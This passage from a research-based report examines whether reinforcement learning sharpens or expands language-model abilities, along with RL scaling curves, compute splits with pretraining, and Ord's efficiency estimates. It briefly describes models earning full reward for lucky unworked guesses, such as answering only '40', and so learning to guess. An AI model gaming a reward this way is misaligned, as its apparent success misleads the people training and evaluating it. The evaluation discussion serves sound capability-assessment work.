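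The gain on problems with 15 to 20 operations is the best evidence for expansion in any of these experiments. The base model solved almost none of these problems even with 128 attempts, and the RL training had not included any of that length. The gain looks like the carry-over from easier to harder problems that was only an assumption in the mathematical arguments. The result on easy problems is less informative, because the base model already solved nearly all of them within 128 attempts, which left little room for any training method to improve pass@128.

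Zhang and colleagues argue that this explains the conflict in the literature. Standard mathematics and programming tests resemble material that pretraining covers heavily, so RL can only sharpen there, while artificial tasks with little coverage leave room for expansion. This fits some of the other data. On one of the sets that the crossover paper used, 500 competition problems, the base model already solved 96.2% within 256 attempts. It fits AIME24 less well, where the base model failed 7 questions of 30 and its RL version solved none of them. (Those seven may simply have been too far beyond the edge.)

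A second experiment in the same paper varied how much of the pretraining data used a particular setting for the problems. When the setting was absent or made up 0.1% of the data, RL on problems in that setting failed. At 1%, RL worked even on problems with 20 operations. Pretraining therefore limited what RL could do, but a small amount of exposure removed the limit. However, 1% of this corpus is 100 million tokens, and the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters. The difference would be large for a real corpus of trillions of tokens, where 1% is tens of billions.

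ProRL (2025) makes the strongest claim for expansion. Its recipe resets the reference model and trains for many more updates than usual on a wide mixture of tasks, which should let the model search more widely and make memorisation less likely. But when Wu and colleagues tested the recipe, the problems the model could no longer solve after training outnumbered those it could newly solve. Long training can apparently expand what a model solves in some areas while reducing the total number of problems it can solve.

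### Twenty problems against nineteen

The newest result supporting sharpening comes from Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a book about training on one or a few graphics processors. Verma compared Qwen3-14B on 30 mathematics problems before and after 200 RL updates. RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 points. With 64 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 20 problems, while the RL model solved 19 of those and none of the other ten.

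The test cost about three dollars, and its result led Verma to cancel a longer RL run. The book calls the result "decisive for our stack" but lists caveats: 30 problems are too few for a tight estimate, the result covers one recipe, and ProRL-style training might do better. Those caveats deserve more weight than the chapter's title, "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". If none of ten problems becomes solvable, the true share that would become solvable could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), a range that includes the 22.6% Wang and colleagues found. The cancelled run could have shown whether more training changes the result.

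Two other facts in the book make the comparison harder to interpret. The starting model already had a "thinking mode", in which it reasons at length before it answers, so its developer had trained it beyond pretraining. The RL version in this test also seems to be the one that did badly elsewhere in the book, where its accuracy on AIME questions in thinking mode fell from 45.8% to 22.2%, averaged over several runs. A similar model that Verma trained with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, stayed at 46.7%. The lost problem at 64 attempts may therefore result from damage caused by that particular way of updating the weights.

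### What changes inside the model

Pass@k treats the model as a sealed box. Several 2026 projects look inside instead, and they mostly find small, localised changes.

Verma measured how much RL changed the probability of each token in the starting model's answers to 32 mathematics prompts. Nearly all of the change was at points where the starting model's next-token predictions had been uncertain. The 5% of tokens with the largest shifts accounted for half of the total change. Verma interprets this as sharpening, in which RL makes the model favor one continuation where several had been plausible and leaves its other predictions alone.

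The measurement fits expansion just as well as sharpening. Suppose a solution depends on ten uncertain choices and the model makes each one correctly 30% of the time. It solves the problem about once in 170,000 attempts. If RL changes only those ten tokens and raises each probability to 90%, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. A token-by-token comparison of the two models would show hardly any difference.

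Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 across 13 checkpoints saved during RL. They planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's working and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its internal activity. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random faulty case above a random sound one, so guessing would score 0.5. For the main type of mistake, the score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, with no detectable change. The same method did find a clear change at the final answer, where a classifier distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93.

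They conclude that RL changed what the model outputs but not its understanding of mistakes. Their data on solved problems give this conclusion little support. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which they take as proof that the model already had the knowledge. But a rise in this share is, if anything, what expansion predicts. The rise also amounts to only three problems out of 128, and they first measured the model after 200 RL updates, so they never tested it before RL. First-attempt accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points over the whole period, and an improvement that small might not require new internal mechanisms. They limit their claim to one model and one task.

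*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) is more useful for understanding when RL works. It sorted training problems by how often small Qwen models solved them in eight attempts. Medium-difficulty problems helped most, and training on a mixture of easy and medium problems worked better than training on the full set, which included the hard ones. This agrees with the edge of competence that Zhang and colleagues found in their artificial problems.

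Training on a single hard problem at a time improved the model a good deal in some runs and left it worse than before in others. The experimenters read the rewarded answers and found that many were correct by accident. In one geometry problem, the model wrote only the number 40 and got the full reward because 40 was correct. GRPO gives a rare success a large weight, so a lucky guess on a hard problem can teach the model to guess. This suggests one way RL can make a model fail problems that the base model could solve, and better checking of the working might prevent some of these failures.

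### Problems with the method

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning for the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME24 questions, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the RL model for 4 of 6. When they removed the AIME24 questions that looked guessable, leaving 18, the curves kept a similar shape. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the crossover, which also appears in programming, where tests are nearly impossible to pass by luck.

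Test results may be contaminated if a base model saw a public question and its answer during training. The model might then reproduce the solution once in several hundred attempts, and pass@1,024 would count this recall as reasoning ability. The AIME24 questions were public in early 2024, months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5. None of the comparisons on standard mathematics tests measures how much contamination matters. If it does matter, it probably makes base models look better at large k, which favours the sharpening view. Artificial problems, such as those about Enigma wheels, avoid this difficulty but may not resemble the tasks people want models to do.

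**Small models and short runs.** The experiments that ran their own RL, or followed someone else's run closely, are tiny by commercial standards:

| Experiment | Parameters | Length of RL | Most attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, own runs | 7 billion | 450 updates | 256 |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 to 12 billion | 100 updates | 128 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.1 billion | 200,000 samples | 128 |
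| Verma | 14 billion | 200 updates | 64 |
| Bangera and Gupta | 1 billion | 2,600 updates | 256 |

The last column matters as much as the others because, at 64 or 128 attempts, a new ability looks the same as one the model already had but rarely showed.

In all of these experiments, the model writes one answer and a program marks it. In an agentic task, such as repairing a large program or breaking into a computer network, the model takes many actions and sees the result of each. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats the single answer as a special case, a sequence of one action. With longer sequences, the training algorithm must determine which of many actions deserved the reward, and the model often sees only part of its environment. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that feedback from an environment could give a model experiences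 beyond anything in its pretraining.

Such experiments can be expensive. If one attempt at a software task costs $5, 1,024 attempts at each of 100 tasks cost $512,000 for a single model. The comparison can also be unfair to base models. A base model that has never learned to operate a command line may fail every time for reasons that have little to do with its ability to find a bug, and almost any training would then look like expansion. Yet software tasks have the longest chains of steps, so improvements to single steps should make the biggest difference there.

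### Using these results

The claim that RL only sharpens is a poor reason to expect progress from RL to stop soon, though it might be a reason to expect each further point to be harder to gain. In the first table, the base model solved 10% of the test problems at the first attempt and 69% within 256 attempts. After 450 updates, the RL model solved 28% at the first attempt. If 69% really were a ceiling, RL would have closed less than a third of the gap between 10% and 69%. None of the six algorithms came within 40 points of that ceiling.

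The choice of training problems also matters to a forecast. Repeating a fixed set of familiar mathematics problems dozens of times seems to produce sharpening and some shrinkage. A large and varied set that gets harder as the model improves has a better chance of producing abilities that the base model lacked. Most published comparisons of models before and after RL involve the first kind of set, but a well-funded developer would aim for the second.

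The 22.6% figure matters most for evaluators. A model can fail a task 128 times in a row and, after 100 updates on the component steps, succeed more often than not. Repeated failure on a whole dangerous task is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially if the model can already do the steps some of the time. It makes sense to test the steps separately and estimate how the model would do overall if each step became reliable. The estimate will be rough, but it takes much less work than thousands of attempts at the whole task.

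If RL makes a model unable to solve some problems it could solve before, an evaluator who tests only the RL version may miss a dangerous task that the base version solves once in 500 attempts. This doesn't matter when users can reach only the RL version. But if a developer publishes both sets of weights, or somebody steals them, evaluators should test both versions, particularly on tasks where an attacker can quickly check each attempt.

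It is unclear how far these findings apply to the largest commercial models. Frontier developers start from much stronger base models and train on far more tasks, including agentic ones. A stronger base model can occasionally solve more problems, which gives RL more successes to reinforce and moves the edge of competence towards harder tasks. It may also have seen nearly everything that current tests measure, in which case RL would look like pure sharpening on those tests. I would guess that the first effect is larger for long tasks, but experiments on models of 14 or 32 billion parameters don't settle this.

 

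A frontier developer could sample its own base model a few thousand times on tasks that its released model solves routinely, and publish how many attempts succeed. The results could settle much of the debate over whether reinforcement learning sharpens existing abilities or adds new ones.

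## Measured scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Most of the comparisons above stopped after a few hundred updates, too early to show where the gains from RL level off. A forecaster needs longer runs, and preferably a formula that predicts a run's final performance from its early results. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted such a formula to experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). The longest run in this Meta-led project took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 updates.

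### The curve and its parameters

The main model had 8 billion parameters and trained on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 updates it attempted another 1,000 problems from the same collection, 16 times each, and the experimenters recorded the share of attempts that passed, which is an estimate of pass@1. They described its growth with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

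C is the RL computation used so far, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. M (C_mid in the paper) is the midpoint, the computation at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A. B is the steepness of the curve. Well past the midpoint, multiplying the computation by ten divides the remaining distance to the ceiling by about 10^B.

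Suppose a training recipe starts with a model at 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1. The table compares it with a second recipe that has a lower ceiling but an earlier midpoint.

| GPU-hours | Ceiling 60%, midpoint 10,000 | Ceiling 50%, midpoint 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32.7% | 36.7% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 46.7% |
| 100,000 | 57.3% | 49.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.7% | 50.0% |

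With the first recipe, the first 10,000 hours add 15 points, the next 90,000 add 12, and the next 900,000 add only 2.4. The second recipe is ahead until about 14,000 hours, so a developer who compared the two at 5,000 hours would choose the one that does worse in a long run. Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this and recommend choosing methods first by their ceilings and then by their speed.

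### How well early fits predicted longer runs

For the 100,000-hour run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, leaving out the first 1,500 because early training is erratic. The second half of the run stayed close to the prediction, and the fitted ceiling was 64.5%. A power law, the usual form for pretraining, did much worse. Fitted to the same data, it gave a ceiling of 100%, and leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered it to 74%. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings that varied by at most 1.5 points either way, so the researchers treat differences of less than about 2 points as noise.

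This test was easier than it sounds because, by the fitted values (a midpoint of 10,909 hours and a steepness of 1.70), the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. For a larger model, the experimenters fitted the curve up to 16,000 hours, where the model had made about 90% of its gain, and followed it to 45,000, where it had made 98%. They showed that they could predict the last part of a curve that was already levelling off, which is useful, but forecasters usually want to know the ceiling much earlier.

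Early data may not contain that information. For example, after 2,000 hours, a model trained with the first recipe in the table would reach 35.0%, and one trained with a recipe that has a ceiling of 90% and a midpoint of 20,000 hours would reach 35.5%. Ordinary noise would hide that difference. After 100,000 hours, the two models would reach 57% and 80%.

### What moves the ceiling

The fitted values for several long runs show how much the set-up matters. The standard run used batches of 768 attempts and allowed about 14,000 tokens per attempt.

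| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batches of 512 | 60.5% | 2,818 | 1.77 |
| Batches of 2,048 | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Larger batches and longer attempts both raised the curve's ceiling by 3.5 points, but reaching its midpoint then took more than four times as much computation. Anyone who tested these changes with only a small amount of computation would therefore have rejected them.

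The most surprising improvement came from computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, which raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. In these systems, one program generates the attempts and another updates the weights, and small rounding differences lead them to compute different probabilities for the same token. The update rule depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so the rounding differences affect training. The choice of loss function (the quantity that training minimises) also mattered. With DAPO's loss function, results also depended on the exact limit on how far one update could raise a token's probability.

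Other choices mainly changed the speed, including how to average the loss over attempts, how to rescale rewards and, according to the paper's abstract, which problems to show the model and when. The paper is not entirely consistent about the choice of problems, because in one experiment, dropping those that the model already solved at least 90% of the time also raised the ceiling.

This is partly because the effect of a choice depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from their final recipe, the ceilings stayed within about 2 points of each other, and the runs differed mostly in speed. Even removing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although the fix still helped the larger one. Several of the improvements seem to protect against the same instabilities, so any one of them can be removed as long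 as the others remain.

### What the ceiling does and doesn't show

The precision fix raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% with the same starting model, so 52% can't have been the base model's limit. The 61% and 64.5% ceilings could also rise with a better recipe, so each is a lower bound on what RL could get out of that model. A developer might argue that its training curve has flattened and that a thief with the weights could therefore get no further. An evaluator should be wary of this argument, because the thief might have a better recipe.

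A ceiling on pass@1 also gives little evidence of whether reinforcement learning sharpens or expands a model's abilities. A model averages 61% if it always solves 61% of the problems and never solves the rest, or if it solves every problem 61% of the time. On the sharpening view, the ceiling should lie near the share of problems the starting model solves at least once in a thousand or so attempts. Khatri and colleagues did not compare the two.

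The results also depend on the task set. More computation in these runs meant more passes over the same 52,000 problems, so the model may have learned all it could from them. Gains on one kind of task also may not carry over to another. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models on mathematics and found steady improvement on other mathematics tests, almost none on programming or science, and a decline on logic puzzles for the larger models.

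It is also unclear whether every RL task has a predictable curve. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained small networks from scratch on two video games. The average game score was a poor basis for extrapolation, so they gave each network an Elo rating, as in chess, by comparing its scores with those of other networks on the same levels. This rating rose by 220 to 240 points for each tenfold increase in computation, and they could extrapolate it over a hundredfold increase. But in one game the best network size did not grow steadily with computation, and they argue that arbitrary RL environments need not follow a scaling law. This is a reason to be cautious about applying curves from mathematics to agentic tasks.

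### Larger base models

The ceiling seems to rise with a larger base model. Scout's ceiling was 10 points above the smaller model's in the standard set-up, and Scout overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL computation. But this is only one comparison, and the models differ in more than size. Scout has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

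Tan and colleagues varied size more systematically, with seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted a power law to the failure rate:

log(failure rate) = −k log C + E, where k = K / (1 + N₀/N)

N is the number of parameters, and k measures how quickly the failure rate falls as computation increases. If k were 0.1, ten times more computation would cut a failure rate of 50% to about 40%. Larger models had higher values of k, but k approaches a limit K as models grow, and the gains became small beyond 32 billion parameters. Early on, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one because a smaller model gets more updates from the same amount of computation. A fit to the smaller models predicted well how quickly the largest one learned.

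Taken literally, this formula has no ceiling, since the failure rate goes to zero with enough computation. It can still be consistent with a sigmoid, because the middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of computation, and Tan and colleagues say their trend holds during the rapid part of the ascent. We can't tell from their data where the trend would have flattened.

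Performance after RL also depends on more than model size. The formula fitted again when the experiment was repeated with Llama 3 models, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama reached about 50% on the held-out problems, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen reached about 59%. The RL settings were identical, so most of the difference presumably comes from what the developers did before RL.

### A joint law for pretraining and RL

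The effect of earlier training on RL is easier to study when researchers control both. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, written as sequences of moves. They then fine-tuned the models on worked examples whose "reasoning" lists possible continuations in chess notation. Finally, they ran GRPO on puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move matched the solution.

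From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, in four model sizes, they derived this law for pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty:

pass@1 = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

L is the pretraining loss, the base model's average error in predicting held-out games. N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the number of arithmetic operations used in RL. f is the pass rate when C is 10^20, the top of the tested range, and g is the gain in pass rate from each tenfold increase in C.

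Their fit for f is approximately 0.03 + 130 e^(−12.85 L), and they fitted a similar curve to the pass rate before RL. Together the two curves give:

| Pretraining loss | Before RL | After 10^20 operations of RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% | 8 points |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% | 14 points |
| 0.45 | 17% | 43% | 26 points |

The slope g also increases with pretraining. A model pretrained on ten times as many tokens gains about 1.7 points more from each tenfold increase in RL computation. Model size has a smaller effect on the slope.

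The law predicted held-out runs with a typical error of 2 points. When Shen and colleagues fitted it only to the smaller models and predicted every run of the largest size, 680 million parameters, the error rose to about 5 points. Predictions for models thousands of times larger would deserve little trust. The straight line in log C holds only approximately and over a limited range, since a pass rate can't exceed 100%.

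Only the models with 20 million parameters trained long enough for a sigmoid fit to give usable ceilings. These ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% across ten runs, and runs with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. This is better evidence than the comparison with Scout, because the runs used the same model size, RL method and puzzles and differed only in the amount of pretraining. So for a fixed recipe, the base model affects where RL levels off.

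The chess setup has a vocabulary of 81 tokens and a perfect checker, so the numbers won't transfer to language models, but the pattern might. Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model mainly on mathematical text, took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens, and ran RL from each. Checkpoints with more pretraining again improved faster and reached higher final performance.

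### The best split of computation

A formula that covers both stages can be used to work out how to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and RL. In the chess experiments, the best share for RL rose with the budget, from about 20% where the 50-million-parameter model was the best choice to about 28% where the 680-million-parameter model was. In the actual runs with the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32%. The best share for pretraining is larger at small budgets because RL achieves little with a weak model. At larger budgets, further pretraining brings diminishing returns and RL starts from a stronger model.

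Pretraining can keep growing while RL's share of the budget rises. If a budget grew tenfold while the RL share went from 20% to 28%, spending on RL would rise 14-fold and spending on pretraining ninefold. The exact share hardly matters, since a fairly wide range of splits gave almost the same result.

For comparison, Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. This comparison is not enough to conclude that DeepSeek used too little RL, because the loss falls much faster with extra data in chess than in language, and a general-purpose model has to do more than solve one kind of puzzle.

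The best split between pretraining and RL also depends on the measure of success. In chess, RL barely improved the larger models' pass@16, and extra pretraining was often the better use of compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) likewise finds that the best division of an RL compute budget between generating attempts, updating the model and grading depends on the target. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number of attempts per problem levels off at a point that depends on the model and on the size and difficulty of the problem set.

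Theory doesn't guarantee that the RL share keeps rising, either. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, analysed a simplified system in which pretraining learns which features of the data matter, and fine-tuning and RL then learn to make decisions from those features. In this system, the best RL share can rise over some budgets and fall over others, and it is larger when the fine-tuning examples contain more errors. The amount of pretraining data also limits the final accuracy, and quadrupling the data halves the smallest achievable error. But this limit follows from an assumption that RL can't change the features, whereas RL on a real language model updates the weights that compute them.

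### What RL did to the chess models

Sharpening is easier to study in chess, because there are few legal moves and experimenters can estimate the probability that the model gives to each. If RL did only the simplest kind of sharpening, it would raise every move's old probability to some power above 1 and rescale, which favours moves that were already likely. Shen and colleagues found that this rule describes the average change but fits individual positions poorly.

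On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already ranked in its top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move with a probability below 5% into the top three. But on hard puzzles it also more often reinforced a wrong move that the model already favoured, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. This helps explain why pass@16 barely improved.

A move with a probability of 4% is within reach, since it turns up about once in 25 attempts. By that standard, even the promotion of these moves counts as sharpening. But as with the chains of steps discussed earlier, a puzzle that needs several such moves in a row could go from almost never solved to often solved.

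### Substitutes or complements

A developer can often reach the same score with more pretraining and less RL, or the reverse. Scout matched the smaller model with a sixth of the RL computation, and at several compute budgets in the chess experiments, a range of splits between pretraining and RL performed nearly equally well. But this substitution has limits. If the fitted ceilings are right, a 20-million-parameter chess model with a ceiling of 12% will never reach 47% with that RL recipe, however long it trains.

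Pretraining and RL are complements in the sense that more pretraining makes RL more productive. In the table of chess results, the same amount of RL adds 8 points to the weakest model's pass rate and 26 to the strongest's. This difference partly depends on how improvement is measured, because RL multiplies the pass rate by roughly 2.3 to 2.5 in each case. In relative terms, pretraining and RL have nearly independent effects that multiply, but in terms of problems solved, each increases the gain from the other.

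Under either description, forecasters who add separate projections for pretraining and RL will get the wrong answer. If base models keep improving, a curve fitted to RL on today's base model will underestimate what the same RL achieves on the next one. If they stop improving, better recipes can still raise the ceiling for a while, as the precision fix did, but with a fixed recipe, each further tenfold increase in RL computation will eventually produce a smaller gain.

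## Estimates of compute efficiency from developers' published results

The fits above come from models that researchers trained and measured themselves. For the largest commercial models, outsiders rely mostly on charts in launch announcements, which usually omit the absolute amounts of computation. Toby Ord, the Oxford researcher who described RL as extremely inefficient, has used these charts to estimate how much RL a given improvement requires. He concludes, in a version of the cost claim, that the early gains took very little computation and that the next ones will be too expensive.

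### Bits per token

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord compares how many bits of information a model can learn from each token it processes. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pretraining, a model predicts each token and can learn from the difference between its prediction and the actual token. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that has already learned how common each token is can gain about 11 bits per token. After training on trillions of tokens, a model can predict the next token fairly well from the preceding text, and Ord estimates that each token then provides about 3 bits of new information.

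In RL with a pass-or-fail check, the model learns at most one bit from each answer, and only after writing the whole answer. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a problem from AIME, the American mathematics contest, and a later version used about 23,000. Agentic tasks take far more. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including input, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that perhaps a million of those tokens were output.

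| Kind of training | Tokens per signal | Information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 | about 3 bits |
| RL on long mathematics answers | over 10,000 | under 0.0001 bits |
| RL on agentic tasks | perhaps 1,000,000 | under 0.000001 bits |

The last two rows are worse than pretraining by factors of about 30,000 and 3 million. Ord's headline range is 1,000 to 1,000,000.

An attempt yields a full bit of information only if the model had an even chance of passing. The baker problem, with two passes in eight attempts, yields about 0.8 bits per attempt. A problem with p = 0.002 yields about 0.02 bits, because the model nearly always fails and each failure adds little information.

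Ord grants that this argument may be much weaker than it first seems. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less than that from either kind of training. A developer can also give partial credit, which carries more than one bit, although it isn't clear how much of the extra information a model could use. Bits also differ in value, since knowing whether an answer was right is nearly always useful, unlike knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

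OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced its first reasoning model, o1, calls the same kind of training "highly data-efficient". RL can get a lot out of a small number of problems and still use an enormous amount of computation on each.

A bigger difficulty is that RL evidently works, whereas a model would hardly change after pretraining if ability depended only on the number of bits learned. Ord's best guess is that RL produces narrower abilities because it provides less information. RL has a history of producing narrow experts. DeepMind's Go program was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses, and training its Atari system on one video game usually interfered with learning another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, which is why GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised their developers. Ord expects fewer such surprises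 from RL.

The experiment in which RL on mathematics barely helped with programming or science fits this hypothesis, though it used much smaller models. If Ord is right, evaluators should expect new dangerous abilities mainly in fields close to those that developers deliberately train for, such as programming. They should also rely less on benchmark scores, good or bad, to predict untested abilities.

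### Comparing slopes in OpenAI's charts

Counting bits doesn't give an exchange rate between RL and other uses of computation. To get one, Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, turns to a pair of graphs from the o1 announcement. Both have accuracy on AIME on the vertical axis and computation on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where equal distances are equal multiples. In one graph OpenAI varied the amount of RL. In the other it varied inference compute, the computation that the model spends on answering. The points lie close to a straight line in each, and each axis covers a factor of about 100. (OpenAI originally left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but a later version has relative ones, which confirm the factor.)

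A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore added about half as much accuracy, so going from 20% to 80% through RL would take about four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as much RL compute.

In effect, Ord assumes that

score = constant + s log₁₀(RL compute) + 2s log₁₀(inference compute)

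where s is the gain from ten times more RL, about 15 percentage points here. To match an increase in inference compute by a factor of x, RL has to increase by x². Tripling the length of a model's answers is then worth about as much as ten times more RL.

He checks both slopes against other charts. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, also climbed from about 20% to 80% on a practice version of AIME with 100 times more inference compute, and so did several families of OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. He adds that scores for some other combinations of model and test flatten out early or climb more slowly. For RL, a chart in OpenAI's launch video for o3 showed accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in training compute, three for o1 and one more for o3.

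The axis of that chart needs some interpretation, because OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* mentions an additional order of magnitude in "training compute" without separating RL from the rest. *How far can reasoning models scale?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, gives a reason to read the axis as RL compute alone. Otherwise, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with most of their pretraining missing, and such models would be unlikely to score 25% on AIME.

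The figure of 10,000 is a fair round number for the two charts. The endpoints of the o1 graph, taken literally, imply that a climb from 20% to 80% would need about 4,300 times more RL. The o3 chart gives about 7,400. Measuring the gains in log-odds, which allows for curves flattening near 0% and 100%, changes these to about 11,000 and 4,500. But because the slopes end up in an exponent, small errors in them change the estimate a lot. It would be 1,000 if the RL line were two-thirds as steep as the inference line, and 100,000 if it were two-fifths as steep.

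Comparisons between models also provide a check on the formula. On OpenAI's charts, o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens, as the formula predicts for ten times more RL. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on SWE-bench, which tests software repair, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Ord says this would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but he has no separate figure for GPT-5's RL, so this comparison is circular. New models also benefit from improvements other than RL, which would make RL look more effective than it is.

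Ord then extends the exchange rate to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute. He cites two estimates, one from work on board games, that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute. Squaring 1,000 gives a million times more RL compute for one such step. This estimate is much less certain than the 10,000 figure because it combines two uncertain exchange rates.

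The shortage of bits doesn't fully explain the shallow RL slope, though Ord at first presented the two as fitting together. A constant disadvantage, even a 10,000-fold one, only moves a line on a logarithmic chart to the right, and each further tenfold increase in computation would still bring the same improvement. The line flattens only if RL gets less efficient as it goes on.

Longer answers could have that effect. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total computation grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more computation yields only ten times more updates. When a critic raised the problem in an online discussion, Ord agreed that constant inefficiency was the wrong kind of explanation and suggested that growing answer length was part of the right one. If so, developers might be able to reduce the problem by limiting answer length. The critic guessed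 that a GPT-sized step would need roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL, not a million.

### Why the early gains were cheap

RL began as a tiny share of training. Suppose it starts at 1% of the cost of pretraining, and the developer then multiplies it by ten again and again:

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
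| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord uses the first increase to illustrate the move from o1 to o3. With about 9% more training compute, OpenAI would have gained as much as it could have by tripling the length, and therefore the cost, of every answer. For a company with very many users, this is a bargain even if RL is inefficient. He estimates that by November 2025 developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training.

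Once RL costs as much as pretraining, scaling it up further substantially raises the total cost of training. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that xAI had already reached that point, and Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. A further millionfold increase in RL would multiply the total cost of training by about 500,000, though Ord uses the rounder figure of a million. He calculates that, for Grok 4, xAI would have to replace each of its 200,000 processors with five new data centres, each as large as the existing one, and use five years' worth of the world's electricity for training.

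Ord's estimate of how much further RL can be scaled cheaply has risen a little. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), he saw room for one more tenfold increase after GPT-5. The November version allowed for a tenfold or hundredfold increase. By February 2026, in an online question-and-answer session (Tremlett and Ord, 2026, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*), he expected about ten times more before RL matched pretraining and another ten times after that, reasoning that OpenAI had already paid for a tenfold larger pretraining run with GPT-4.5. He therefore expected appreciable slowing from 2027 rather than in 2026.

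The arithmetic in the table doesn't depend on reading any slopes, and it is the most secure part of Ord's case. Its implications for progress are less certain, since developers can also get more from the same money. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* estimates that better algorithms multiply effective computation by roughly three each year and better hardware by 1.4, which together give a tenfold increase about every 1.6 years without extra spending. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years and a millionfold increase nearly ten. If Ord is right that a GPT-sized step requires a millionfold increase, RL alone would deliver one in about a decade at constant cost, which is slow but within the foreseeable future.

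Developers might also be able to afford the higher costs. In the February discussion, Ben West asked about an OpenAI post in which the company's compute and revenue had both roughly tripled each year. If stronger models bring in revenue as fast as they add costs, developers could keep paying exponentially rising costs. Ord suspected that revenue mostly determines how much compute OpenAI can buy, rather than the reverse. He doubted that ten times more compute in one of those years would have produced ten times more revenue. Two similar graphs covering a few years aren't enough to establish the direction of causation.

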